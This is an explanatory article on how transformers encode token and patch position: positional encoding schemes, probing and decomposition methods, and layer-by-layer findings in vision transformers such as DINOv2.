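# How Transformers Represent Token Position Across Their Layers, and What This Means for Interpretability

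## What does it mean for a transformer to know where a token is?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, such as pieces of text or image patches, into a sequence of vectors, then revises those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It now underlies almost all large language models and many image models.

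Order affects the meaning of most of what transformers process. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same three words but mean different things. The recurrent networks that came before the transformer read a sentence one word at a time, so order was part of the computation. A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel, and its main operation, attention, takes no account of order on its own. Designers therefore supply position separately, which they can do in several ways.

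A transformer can know where a token is in two senses. The token's vector may change in a regular way with its position, so that an observer could work out the position from the vector. Or the network's output may depend on position even though no vector records it. The difference matters to interpretability researchers, who study what a network's internal vectors represent, because tools that read those vectors can detect position only in the first case.

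### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A token is the unit a transformer processes. In text, it is usually a frequent word or a common word piece such as "ing" or "pre". *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 tokens if each character is a token, counting spaces and the period, and 7 if each word is. In an image model, a token is usually a square patch. A token's absolute position is its place relative to a fixed origin, such as the 50th token or row 3, column 7. Relative position is the offset between two tokens, wherever they are.

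The model starts by replacing each token with a vector from a learned table. The vector had 512 dimensions in the original transformer and has thousands in large current models. Each layer then changes it in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

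new vector = old vector + output of the step

The vector for a token is therefore a running sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added since. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer is the token's hidden state. The original design also rescales the sum after each addition, while many later models rescale only the copy that enters each step. Because layers add to the sum rather than replace it, a position vector added at the input stays there unless later layers cancel it, although it may become a small part of the total.

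### Attention, and why it ignores order

An attention layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the inner product of i's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key dimension d and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

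output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

A layer runs several such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and these are called heads. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

In the formula, i and j are only labels. For example, when attention updates "bites" in "dog bites man", the exponentials of the scores might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "bites" and 1 for "man", which gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the values are single numbers, 3 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and 12 for "man", the output is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5. In "man bites dog" the three tokens have the same queries, keys and values, so the sum has the same terms in a different order and is still 4.5. The feed-forward network cannot restore the difference because it handles each token alone, and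 further layers cannot because they repeat the same kind of calculation on the same set of vectors in both sentences.

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) gives the general result as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where the rows of X are the token vectors and P is any reordering of them. Shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and has no other effect. Phuong and Hutter write that without a position signal, the model would treat sequences as "bags of words".

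Language models that generate text from left to right add a causal mask, which breaks the symmetry by setting the weight of all later tokens to zero. In "dog bites man", "bites" can now attend only to "dog" and itself, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and its output is 2. In "man bites dog", it attends to "man" and itself with weights 1/2 and 1/2, and its output is 6. But the mask only separates earlier tokens from later ones, so within a single layer, swapping two earlier tokens doesn't change the update of a later one.

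### Ways of supplying position

An absolute position embedding (APE) is a vector for each position, which the model adds to the token's vector once, at the input. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves. For position pos and the pair of dimensions numbered i, out of d in total, the two entries are

sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d)).

Li compares each pair of dimensions to the hand of a clock. With eight dimensions there are four hands, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fastest hand distinguishes neighbouring tokens but repeats after about six, while the slower hands distinguish distant tokens. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because a shift by a fixed number of tokens is the same linear operation wherever it starts, which they expected would help a model attend by relative position. They got nearly identical results with a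 table of learned vectors, one per position, though such a table has no entries for positions beyond its length.

With an APE, content and position share one vector from the start. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this vector as a content part plus a position part. The attention score between two tokens then splits into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Splitting the vector this way is a method of analysis, and a trained network may not keep the two parts separate.

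Other schemes leave the token's vector alone and change the attention scores. In Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, the method is a penalty that grows with distance, which they call attention with linear biases (ALiBi). Leaving out the usual scaling, the score between positions i and j becomes

qᵢ·kⱼ − s·|i − j|,

where s is a fixed slope for each head. With eight heads the slopes run 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A key ten tokens back loses 5 points in the steepest head, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 150 relative to an equally good match at the current token. In the shallowest head it loses 0.04, which hardly matters. The aim was to handle texts longer than those in training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters that trained on 1,024 tokens predicted text of 2,048 tokens as well as a sinusoidal model that trained on the full 2,048.

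Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, turns the queries and keys at each layer where it applies. It divides each query and key into pairs of dimensions, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R(m) for the rotation at position m. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so

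R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m),

and the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n)k) = qᵀR(n−m)k.

The inner product depends on the two absolute positions only through their offset. In a plane where vectors rotate by 0.1 radians per position, positions 50 and 53 give angles of 5.0 and 5.3 radians, and positions 100 and 103 give 10.0 and 10.3. The difference is 0.3 radians in both cases, so if the query and key were the same unit vector before rotation, their inner product is cos 0.3, or about 0.955, for either pair. A single rotated query still depends on its absolute position, which cancels only in the inner product with a rotated key.

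A real head has many planes, and in the standard version they turn at speeds from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. RoPE need not make attention fade with distance, although people often say it does and Su and colleagues offered this as an argument for it. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. RoPE lets a head's attention depend on distance, and training determines how, whereas ALiBi always favours nearby tokens.

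A position in an image has two coordinates, so RoPE is usually extended to images by using some of its rotation planes for the row and the rest for the column. From a patch at row 3, column 7 to one at row 5, column 4, the row planes rotate two steps forward and the column planes three steps backward. Any other pair of patches with the same offset has the same differences in rotation. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of language, vision and 3D models.

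Some models use no positional encoding in some or all of their attention layers, an option called NoPE. In such a layer, information about token order can come only from the causal mask or from the hidden states produced by earlier layers.

For studying hidden states, the main difference between these schemes is where position information enters the model. An APE adds it to the residual stream before the first layer. RoPE and ALiBi change the attention scores but not the values, and Press and colleagues point out that the output of each layer then contains no explicit position information. If absolute position can be read from the hidden states of a RoPE model, the layers have computed it.

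### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small linear model that estimates some property from a hidden state. To probe for position, a researcher runs the transformer on many inputs, saves the hidden states at one layer together with the true positions, fits the probe on part of the data and scores it on the rest. The transformer stays unchanged throughout. The probe can be trained either to identify the exact position or to estimate it as a number. Researchers keep the probe linear partly because a more powerful one might work out the position from indirect evidence in the hidden state. In addition, the model's own queries, keys and values are linear functions of the (rescaled) hidden state, so the next layer can also easily access any property that a linear probe can read.

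A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a property in mind. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the a's measure how strongly each direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so most of the a's are zero for any one token. Researchers call the directions latents or features, and they interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole hidden state, so any position information in that state must be represented by the latents or left in the reconstruction error.

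### Reading position, counting its dimensions and testing its use

A successful probe shows only that an observer can read position from the hidden state, not how many dimensions position takes up. A model could give each of 1,000 positions its own pattern across hundreds of directions, or it could place all 1,000 along one straight line. A probe might estimate position well in either case, but it would take a much smaller disturbance to mix up neighbouring positions on the line.

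Being able to read a token's position from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it, because later layers may not act on that information. An attention head can also use position without any hidden state recording it. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head, which always attends to the previous token. Its key is the same vector for every token, and its query is that vector rotated back by one step, so RoPE lines the two up exactly when the key is one place behind. They found heads that work nearly this way in Google's Gemma 7B.

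Testing whether a model uses position information requires an intervention. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In one task, the prompt assigns objects to boxes, and the model has to output the box that holds a certain object. They paired the prompts so that, after the copy, retrieval by place in the list would give one box and retrieval by content would give another. In all thirteen models with RoPE in every layer, retrieval by place was the most common of the three mechanisms they tracked. In the nine models whose position scheme varies between layers, one of the two content-based mechanisms was the most common.

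### Which models use which scheme

The older schemes appear mainly in older models. BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first vision transformers add a learned APE. The open model families BLOOM and MPT use ALiBi (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). RoPE then became the usual choice for text, and models applied it in every layer at first.

Many newer designs alternate local layers, where a token attends only to a window of recent tokens, with global layers that cover the whole context. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in these models' global layers from full RoPE to p-RoPE, which leaves out the slowest rotations, and most recently to NoPE. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, with entries up to late November 2026, shows how varied open-weight models have become.

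| Scheme | Examples |
|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, IBM's Granite 4.1 |
| RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global layers | Gemma 4 |
| RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global layers | Command R7B, Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 |
| Learned bias for each relative position | Thinking Machines Lab's 975-billion-parameter model of July 2026 |
| NoPE attention mixed with recurrent layers | Kimi K3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |

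In Kimi K3, the recurrent layers process tokens in order, and their gating and decay provide the position information that the attention layers lack. How closed models encode position is often unknown. Li notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 does not disclose its scheme, and a model's context length is not enough to infer it.

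## How is position measured inside a layer, and when does it count as compressed?

Researchers who write that position fades in a network's later layers may mean different things. Compression means position occupies fewer dimensions of the hidden state. Attenuation means position makes up a smaller share of the hidden state's magnitude. Loss means a probe can no longer read position to a stated precision, such as the exact patch, or the row to within two rows. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

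### Separating position from content by averaging

A hidden state mixes position with everything else the model represents about a token. The simplest way to isolate position is to average. If a researcher runs thousands of texts through a language model and averages the hidden states of the 50th token at one layer, the differences between the words tend to cancel, and whatever all 50th tokens have in common remains. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turned this into a full decomposition. For the token at position t of text c, at a given layer,

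h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The vector pos(t) is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over all positions of text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. Statisticians call this split two-way analysis of variance and use it to separate the effects of two factors on a measurement.

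Suppose hidden states are single numbers and there are two texts of two tokens each, with values 1 and 5 in text A and 3 and 11 in text B. The overall average is 5. The averages at the two positions are 2 and 8, so pos is −3 for the first position and +3 for the second. The averages of the two texts are 3 and 7, so ctx is −2 for A and +2 for B. For the first token of A, the overall average, pos and ctx add up to 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, but the value is 1, so the residual is 1. The value rises by 4 between the tokens of text A and by 8 between those of text B. The pos terms contain only the average rise of 6, and the residuals contain the difference between the two rises.

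The vectors pos(1), pos(2) and so on form the positional basis. Song and Zhong note that it is not a basis in the strict mathematical sense. The vectors always sum to zero, so they are linearly dependent. Song and Zhong computed the positional basis for each large model from texts of 512 tokens. They left out the first token, which attracts so much attention that it distorts the results, and the final layer, where they found little positional component.

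*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts the method to images. It splits the hidden state of each patch into a layer mean, a positional mean and a content remainder. It has no separate term for the average of each image, so the remainder corresponds to the sum of ctx and resid. The paper estimates the means from 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

A positional basis can also come from a probe. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes linear classifiers that predict a patch's position in DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. Each classifier has one weight vector for each of the 256 positions, and these vectors serve as the basis. Averaging gave similar results in that model, but the two methods can differ. A classifier gives more weight to directions in which little besides position varies, so a change in content between layers can change its weights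 even if the positional averages stay the same.

### Counting dimensions and measuring size

To count the dimensions that position occupies, a researcher puts the pos vectors side by side in a matrix P. The rank of P is the number of dimensions they span. With real data this number is almost useless, since a little sampling noise makes the vectors span nearly every dimension available. Stable rank is a less sensitive alternative:

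stable rank = ‖P‖²_F / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all entries of P. It also equals the sum of the squared singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure, in decreasing order, how far the vectors extend along perpendicular directions. If the vectors extend equally far in k of these directions and not at all in the others, the stable rank is k. Directions in which the vectors barely extend add almost nothing to the stable rank.

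However, a stable rank near 1 may mean only that position varies much more in one direction than in the others, which can still carry information. With one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, the stable rank is 109/100, or 1.09, even though position varies in ten directions. Song and Zhong also used another estimate, ScreeNOT, which counts the singular values that stand out from noise. In the first layers of Llama 2 on web text, the stable rank was 1.00, while ScreeNOT gave 10 or 11.

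To measure attenuation, Song and Zhong divided the largest singular value of the positional part by that of all the hidden states, after subtracting μ from each. This ratio compares only the strongest direction of each. It was 1.000 at GPT-2's input, even though the hidden states there also contain the embedding of each word. A ratio of total variances includes all directions, so it is closer to what "share" ordinarily means.

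### Exact-position probes and coordinate probes

An exact-position probe is a linear classifier with one class per position. It computes a score wₖ·h + bₖ for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) used models that cut an image into 14 × 14 patches, so its probe had 196 classes and guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. All wrong predictions count equally, whether the predicted patch is next to the correct one or in the opposite corner.

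A coordinate probe is a linear regression that estimates the row and column as numbers, and its score takes account of how large the errors are:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average position).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the centre of the image has an R² of 0. On data the probe has not seen, R² can fall below zero. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on about 2.5% of the patches and tested them on the rest. They explain that negative values arise when the features of the test patches are distributed differently from those of the training patches. A negative value does not mean that the estimates run in the opposite direction to the true coordinates.

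Image content can inflate both scores. In photographs the sky is usually at the top, so a probe can learn that blue patches have low row numbers without using any positional signal. Pawlowsky and colleagues avoided this by probing on microscope images of materials, which look the same in every direction, and repeated the test on white noise. Mannes and colleagues used ordinary photographs but shuffled the patches.

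### Comparing similarity with distance

Shuffling was already part of another measure, which needs no trained probe. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, proposed the spatial similarity distance correlation (SSDC). For every pair of patches i and j, it takes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of their hidden states, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and ignores their lengths. It also takes their distance on the grid, Dᵢⱼ, as the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Then

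SSDC = Spearman correlation of Sᵢⱼ with −Dᵢⱼ over all pairs.

Spearman's correlation compares rank orders, so it does not assume that the drop in similarity with distance follows a particular curve. A value near 1 means closer patches almost always have more similar hidden states, and a value near 0 means similarity does not consistently rise or fall with distance.

Neighbouring patches in an ordinary photograph tend to look alike, so a high SSDC alone is weak evidence that a network represents position. Mannes found that even untrained networks with no position embeddings scored between 0.57 and 0.64. To control for this, one can shuffle the patch contents after the model has turned them into vectors, while each place in the sequence keeps its own positional signal. Neighbouring places then hold unrelated pieces of the image, so any remaining link between distance and similarity must come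 from position. Under this test, scores fell to about zero at every layer for the networks Mannes trained without position embeddings, but remained substantial for networks with learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings.

Mannes calls SSDC a "coarse proxy", and later results show that it can differ widely from a probe's accuracy. In four vision transformers with an absolute position embedding, Mannes and colleagues reassigned the learned position vectors to random patches. Each place in the grid still received its own fixed vector, and a probe two blocks into the network identified the exact position at least 99.9% of the time. SSDC fell to 0.01 or less because neighbouring places no longer had similar vectors. SSDC therefore measures whether the code for position is arranged like the grid, and a probe can read position accurately even when the code lacks that arrangement.

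A smaller fall in SSDC also doesn't mean that less information was lost. In one RoPE model, Mannes and colleagues switched off all the rotations that depend on the row. SSDC fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the accuracy of a probe for the row dropped to chance. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen rotation planes, SSDC fell further, to 0.05, but probes still identified the row and the column about 41% of the time each, against 7% by chance.

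### A worked grid

In an invented example, an image of 16 × 16 patches has 256 positions, which can be coded in two ways. A one-hot code gives each position its own dimension, with one fixed value there and zero everywhere else. Once the average is subtracted, these vectors span 255 dimensions equally, so the rank and stable rank are both 255. A row-and-column code uses two dimensions, one for the row number and one for the column number, with neighbouring patches 1 unit apart. Its rank and stable rank are both 2.

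We can add Gaussian noise to every dimension to represent everything else that affects the hidden state. In the row-and-column code, we use noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best guess at the exact position is the nearest grid point. For an inner row, this guess is right when the noise along that axis is smaller than half a step, which happens about 20% of the time. For an outermost row, it is right about 60% of the time, because noise that pushes the point off the grid still leaves that row nearest. The average over the 16 rows is 25%, and the same is true of columns. The guess must get both the row and the column right, so it finds the exact position about 6% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance.

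The coordinate probe does much better on the same hidden states. Row numbers from 1 to 16 have a variance of (16² − 1)/12 = 21.25, and the noise has a variance of 4, so

R² = 21.25 / (21.25 + 4) ≈ 0.84.

The probe's typical error is 1.8 rows, compared with 4.6 for always guessing the middle row. Coarse position information is largely intact, though most of the finer detail is gone.

If the noise falls to 0.1, a mistake requires a deviation of five standard deviations, so exact decoding is almost perfect in the same two dimensions. A linear classifier can separate 256 classes in a plane because it can pick the nearest grid point. The squared distance from a hidden state x to a grid point m is |x|² − 2x·m + |m|², and |x|² is the same for every grid point. The nearest point is therefore the one with the largest x·m − |m|²/2, which is a linear function of x with intercept −|m|²/2.

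To make the comparison fair, we scale the one-hot code so that its total variance equals that of the row-and-column code, 42.5. The four combinations are then as follows.

| Code | Noise per dimension | Stable rank | Exact position correct | Coordinate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.1 | 255 | nearly 100% | 0.94 |
| Row and column | 0.1 | 2 | nearly 100% | over 0.99 |
| One-hot | 2 | 255 | about 66% | 0.04 |
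| Row and column | 2 | 2 | about 6% | 0.84 |

When there is little noise, going from 255 dimensions to 2 compresses the position code with almost no loss of position information. Raising the noise in the row-and-column code from 0.1 to 2 makes exact position unrecoverable, but this isn't compression because the rank stays at 2.

With more noise, the one-hot code still keeps exact positions distinct, because every pair is about 9 units apart, but it spreads the row number so thinly over 256 dimensions that a regression can hardly recover it. The row-and-column code places neighbours only 1 unit apart, so they are easily confused, but it keeps the top of the image far from the bottom. If a network changed from the one-hot code to the row-and-column code between two layers at this noise level, exact accuracy would collapse and coordinate R² would rise. Someone who measured only one of them would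 report either a loss or a gain of positional information, depending on which they measured.

A similar gap appears in practice. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that coordinate R² in DINOv2 stays fairly steady across layers, although earlier work had shown exact-position accuracy falling.

To illustrate attenuation, we can add content to the row-and-column code with noise of 0.1, placing the content in other dimensions with a total variance of 42.5. Position then accounts for half of the total variance. If later layers make the content's variance a hundred times larger, position falls to about 1%, but both probes perform just as well because they can ignore the dimensions that hold the content. With a limited number of training examples, the positional directions might be harder for a real probe to pick out, but the information would still be there.

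SSDC is also undefined on this grid for a noiseless one-hot code, because every pair of different positions is equally similar. For the row-and-column code, SSDC is distorted because cosine similarity does not depend on how far a point lies from the origin. If the origin is the centre of the grid, a patch next to the centre and the corner patch on the same diagonal have a similarity of 1, although they are 14 steps apart. Two patches diagonally opposite each other across the centre have a similarity of −1, although they are only 2 steps apart. The distortion shrinks if all hidden states share a large constant component, as they may in a trained model.

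On this evidence, position counts as compressed only if the rank of the positional basis falls, preferably by more than one estimate of rank. A drop in probe accuracy alone is not enough. Researchers who claim that position is lost should also state the precision at which it can no longer be read.

### What averages and linear probes miss

The positional basis contains only what tokens at the same position share on average. Suppose a model stored the row number as a positive value in outdoor scenes and a negative value in indoor scenes. If the two were equally frequent, the values would average to zero at every position and the positional basis would be empty, even though anyone who knew the scene type could read the row directly. A single linear probe for both scene types would also fail. Similarly, if a language model counted words from the start of each sentence, averaging over absolute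 positions would remove most of the count, because sentences start at different places in different texts. Such information goes into the residual term, which Song and Zhong describe as "not negligible" but did not study in depth.

A related problem affects a common check on the decomposition. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* reports that linear probes could not read position above chance from the content remainder at any layer, in either of the two models tested. The paper presents this as confirmation that the split isolates position from content. But a linear probe would fail here whatever the hidden states were like. Write h′ for a hidden state after the average at its position has been subtracted, and y(t) for the probe's target at position t. A least-squares probe gets its weights from the covariance between the two, which is

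average of h′·y(t) over all tokens = average over t of [average of h′ at t]·y(t) = 0,

because the average of h′ is zero at every position. The best weights are therefore zero, and the probe gives the same answer for every patch. The same is true of a logistic classifier when every position is equally common, since its loss has its minimum at zero weights. Testing on new images does check that the averages were estimated accurately, but it cannot show that no position is left. For example, hidden states might vary ten times as much on the right half of the image as on the left. After subtraction both halves have an average of zero and a linear probe learns nothing, but the length of the vector still gives away the half, and the model's feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear, could use it.

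Studies of transformer layers also use "compression" to mean a fall in the intrinsic dimension of the whole cloud of hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent variables needed to describe where the points lie. Estimators infer this dimension from how the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about two if the points lie on a curve, four on a surface and 2ᵈ in d dimensions. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) used an estimator of this type on four language models and found that the intrinsic dimension of function words such as "the" and "of" rises and falls earlier than that of content words such as nouns and verbs.

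Those changes concern everything that varies between tokens, including meaning and grammar, so they could occur even if the positional basis stayed the same. Intrinsic dimension and rank also differ for position alone. A curve that winds through 50 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number locates any point on it, but its rank is 50.

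## What happens to patch position across the layers of a vision transformer?

Two studies track patch position layer by layer in DINOv2, which uses learned absolute position embeddings, and one also compares DINOv2 with a model trained on labelled photographs. In both models, a linear probe identifies a token's exact patch position almost perfectly in the early layers but only about a fifth of the time in the deepest ones. The shape of the position representation across the layers differs between the two models.

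### Exact position in DINOv2

Both studies use DINOv2-B, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions and divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. It also has five tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. One is the class token, which collects information about the whole image, and the other four are registers, which the model uses as working space.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* ran one million ImageNet photographs through the model and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's position. The classifier is almost always right up to layer 8, after which its accuracy drops sharply. Its weight vectors for the 256 patches also span fewer directions with depth, as their stable rank falls steadily to about 2. Plotted along their main directions, the vectors form a scattered cloud in the early layers and a smooth sheet in the last ones.

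Over the first eight layers, the rank falls while accuracy stays near perfect, so DINOv2 compresses position without losing it. As the worked grid showed, a rank of 2 does not explain the later drop in accuracy. The noise from the rest of the hidden state must have increased relative to the distance between neighbouring patches, making them easier to confuse. The probe results do not show whether the noise grew or the distance shrank.

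The classifier identifies the class and register tokens at every layer, including the last. This is weak evidence that position survives, because each of these tokens starts from its own learned vector and has a role that no patch has, which a classifier can use to tell them apart. The researchers also trained an SAE on the model and found hundreds of latents that were active only on registers. Many of these responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

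*Into the Rabbit Hull* compares the change in how patches represent position to a move from place-cell coding to axis coding, both known from neuroscience. Place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in rats in 1971, each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In axis coding, which Chang and Tsao described in 2017 for neurons that respond to faces, a cell's activity rises steadily along one dimension. By this comparison, the early layers would resemble the one-hot code of the worked grid, and the last layers would resemble its row-and-column code.

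The smooth sheet in the last layers fits axis coding well. The evidence for place cells is the high rank of the early layers, which could have other causes. For example, a set of waves of many lengths across the image also spans many dimensions, although no single wave marks a place. Mannes and colleagues examined early features directly in four other APE models, including the original DINO, and found a code between the two. After two blocks, about 20 SAE latents carried much of the position signal, and most of them covered a band of neighbouring rows or columns.

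### Position in maps of a single image

Researchers often display DINOv2's hidden states as colour maps. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the patches of an image differ most, then the perpendicular direction in which they differ next most, and so on. When the first three components are shown as red, green and blue, the colours change smoothly and follow the outlines of objects. Position also changes smoothly across an image, so the smoothness might come from position information left in the hidden states.

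*Into the Rabbit Hull* tests this in two ways. The first test compares the positional basis with the principal components of single images. On average, position lines up with roughly the third to fifth components, not the strongest two. The second test removes everything along the position classifier's weight vectors from each hidden state, then redraws the map. The colours still change smoothly and follow the objects.

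The first result means that at least two directions of content vary more than position does in a typical photograph. Position probably starts out much stronger. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found that, at the input of a supervised model of the same size, the position embedding was 1.2 times as long as the average vector for a patch's content. If DINOv2 starts out similarly, position is weakened as well as compressed by the end. Consistent with this, *INSID3* (2026) reports that a DINOv2 patch tends only weakly to match the patch at the same place in another image, whereas this tendency is strong in DINOv3.

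However, the ranking of the components depends on the image. Pawlowsky and colleagues drew the same kind of map for photographs, satellite images and microscope images, and the positional gradients were more of a problem in images less like ordinary photographs. When content varies little, position can move up into the first three components.

The second test shows that the position information the classifier relied on is not the only source of the smoothness. This is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches in a photograph usually belong to the same object. The removal may also have been incomplete. If the model records the row along two directions, one clean and one noisy, a classifier would rely mainly on the clean direction, and deleting it would leave the noisy one in place. Training a new classifier after the removal would show how much position information was left.

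Image classification seems to need little of the position information that remains in the last layer. *Franca* (2025) describes a method for removing spatial bias from a model's final features and applies it to a retrained DINOv2. ImageNet classification accuracy barely changed, from 81.2% to 81.0%. The score for tracking objects through a video rose from 63.1 to 69.2, perhaps because objects move between frames and position information interferes with matching them.

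Position matters much more in the early layers. Mannes and colleagues moved the positional features between patches after two blocks in their four APE models, leaving the image unchanged, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points. In a separate test, they set the features to zero, and the spatial arrangement of the hidden states did not recover at any later layer. These models therefore seem to depend on their initial position code rather than build a new one.

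### A supervised model flattens the grid

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* compares DINOv2-B with ViT-B/16, a model trained to classify labelled photographs. Like DINOv2-B, ViT-B/16 has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, but its grid is 14 × 14. Using 5,000 photographs, the researchers trained an exact-position probe at each layer and computed the positional averages. They plotted these averages along their first three principal components and viewed the plots from five angles.

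| | Supervised ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, early layers | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Exact position, layers 5 to 8 | Falls quickly | Stays much higher |
| Exact position, deepest layers | About 20% | About 20% |
| Shape of the positional averages | Nearly a line by layer 5 | A sheet at every layer |

The researchers scored the probes on all tokens, including those used for training, so the accuracies may be slightly too high. Even so, both models still hold a good deal of position information in the final layer, since 20% is about 50 times chance for DINOv2 and 40 times chance for the supervised model.

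The sheet in the early layers of DINOv2 is compatible with the high rank that *Into the Rabbit Hull* found there, because a plot of three components leaves out the others. In the early layers, the strongest directions may already form a map of the image while many weaker ones help to separate neighbouring patches. If the later layers lost mainly the weaker directions, the rank would fall and the sheet would remain. This would also explain why information about exact position degrades first, although neither study tested this.

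The flattening of the supervised model's patches to nearly a line is good evidence that one direction comes to dominate the position code, but not that the other position information is lost. If the model kept each patch's row perfectly and lost its column altogether, a probe would have to guess among 14 columns and would be right 7% of the time. The actual figure is about 20%, so more than one coordinate survives. The second coordinate may lie in directions too weak to stand out in a plot of the strongest components, but which a probe can amplify. Or the patches may be spread along the line in an order that keeps many of them apart.

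In the same study, the researchers also correlated each layer's hidden states with those of every other layer, before and after subtracting the positional averages. The change in correlation suggests how much position contributes to the hidden states as a whole. In DINOv2, the early and late layers were much less correlated after the subtraction, so a large part of their similarity came from a position signal that persisted across layers. In the supervised model, the subtraction made little difference.

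The researchers link these results to DINOv2's known advantage over supervised models in recognising objects by their overall shape. They believe that a stable map of the image lets the model relate the parts of an object to one another while it refines what each part represents. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across two models. Testing it would require flattening the map inside DINOv2 and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising shape.

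### Position and content in attention

The same study also asks how much attention depends on position. In a given head, the score between a query token i and a key token j, before scaling, is

hᵢᵀWhⱼ,

where h is a token's hidden state and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers write each hidden state as m + p + c, for the layer mean, the positional mean and the content remainder. The score then splits into nine terms, such as cᵢᵀWcⱼ for content with content and cᵢᵀWpⱼ for content with position. Combining terms that differ only in which token is the query leaves six types of interaction. The "energy" of each type is based on the squared size of its terms.

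An interaction of content with position might lead a patch that shows an eye to attend to the region below it, while one of position with position might lead every patch on the left to attend to the right, whatever the image shows. The study reports the following pattern across the layers:

- In both models, content with content and content with position together account for most of the energy, and they dominate most clearly in the deeper layers.
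- At every layer, DINOv2 devotes more energy to content with position than the supervised model does.
- Purely positional interactions still occur late in DINOv2. In the tenth of its 12 layers, the researchers found some that follow left-to-right or top-to-bottom gradients.

The last of these findings shows that, at the tenth layer, some parts of the attention computation still respond to where patches are, even though the accuracy of the probe for exact position has already dropped. A left-to-right gradient requires only coarse position, which a two-dimensional sheet can provide.

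The researchers also used the singular value decomposition of W to divide each head into 64 independent channels. Most channels specialise in one type of interaction. In the supervised model, a few channels carry most of the energy, while DINOv2 spreads it over many.

Energy is an imperfect guide to a term's effect on attention. Softmax depends only on differences between the scores of different keys, so a term that is the same for every key has no effect on the attention weights. This applies to every term in which the key contributes only the layer mean m. For example, pᵢᵀWm is the same for every key, so it adds energy to the combined type for position and layer mean without changing where a patch attends. The two leading types do not have this problem, because the key's part of each differs between tokens.

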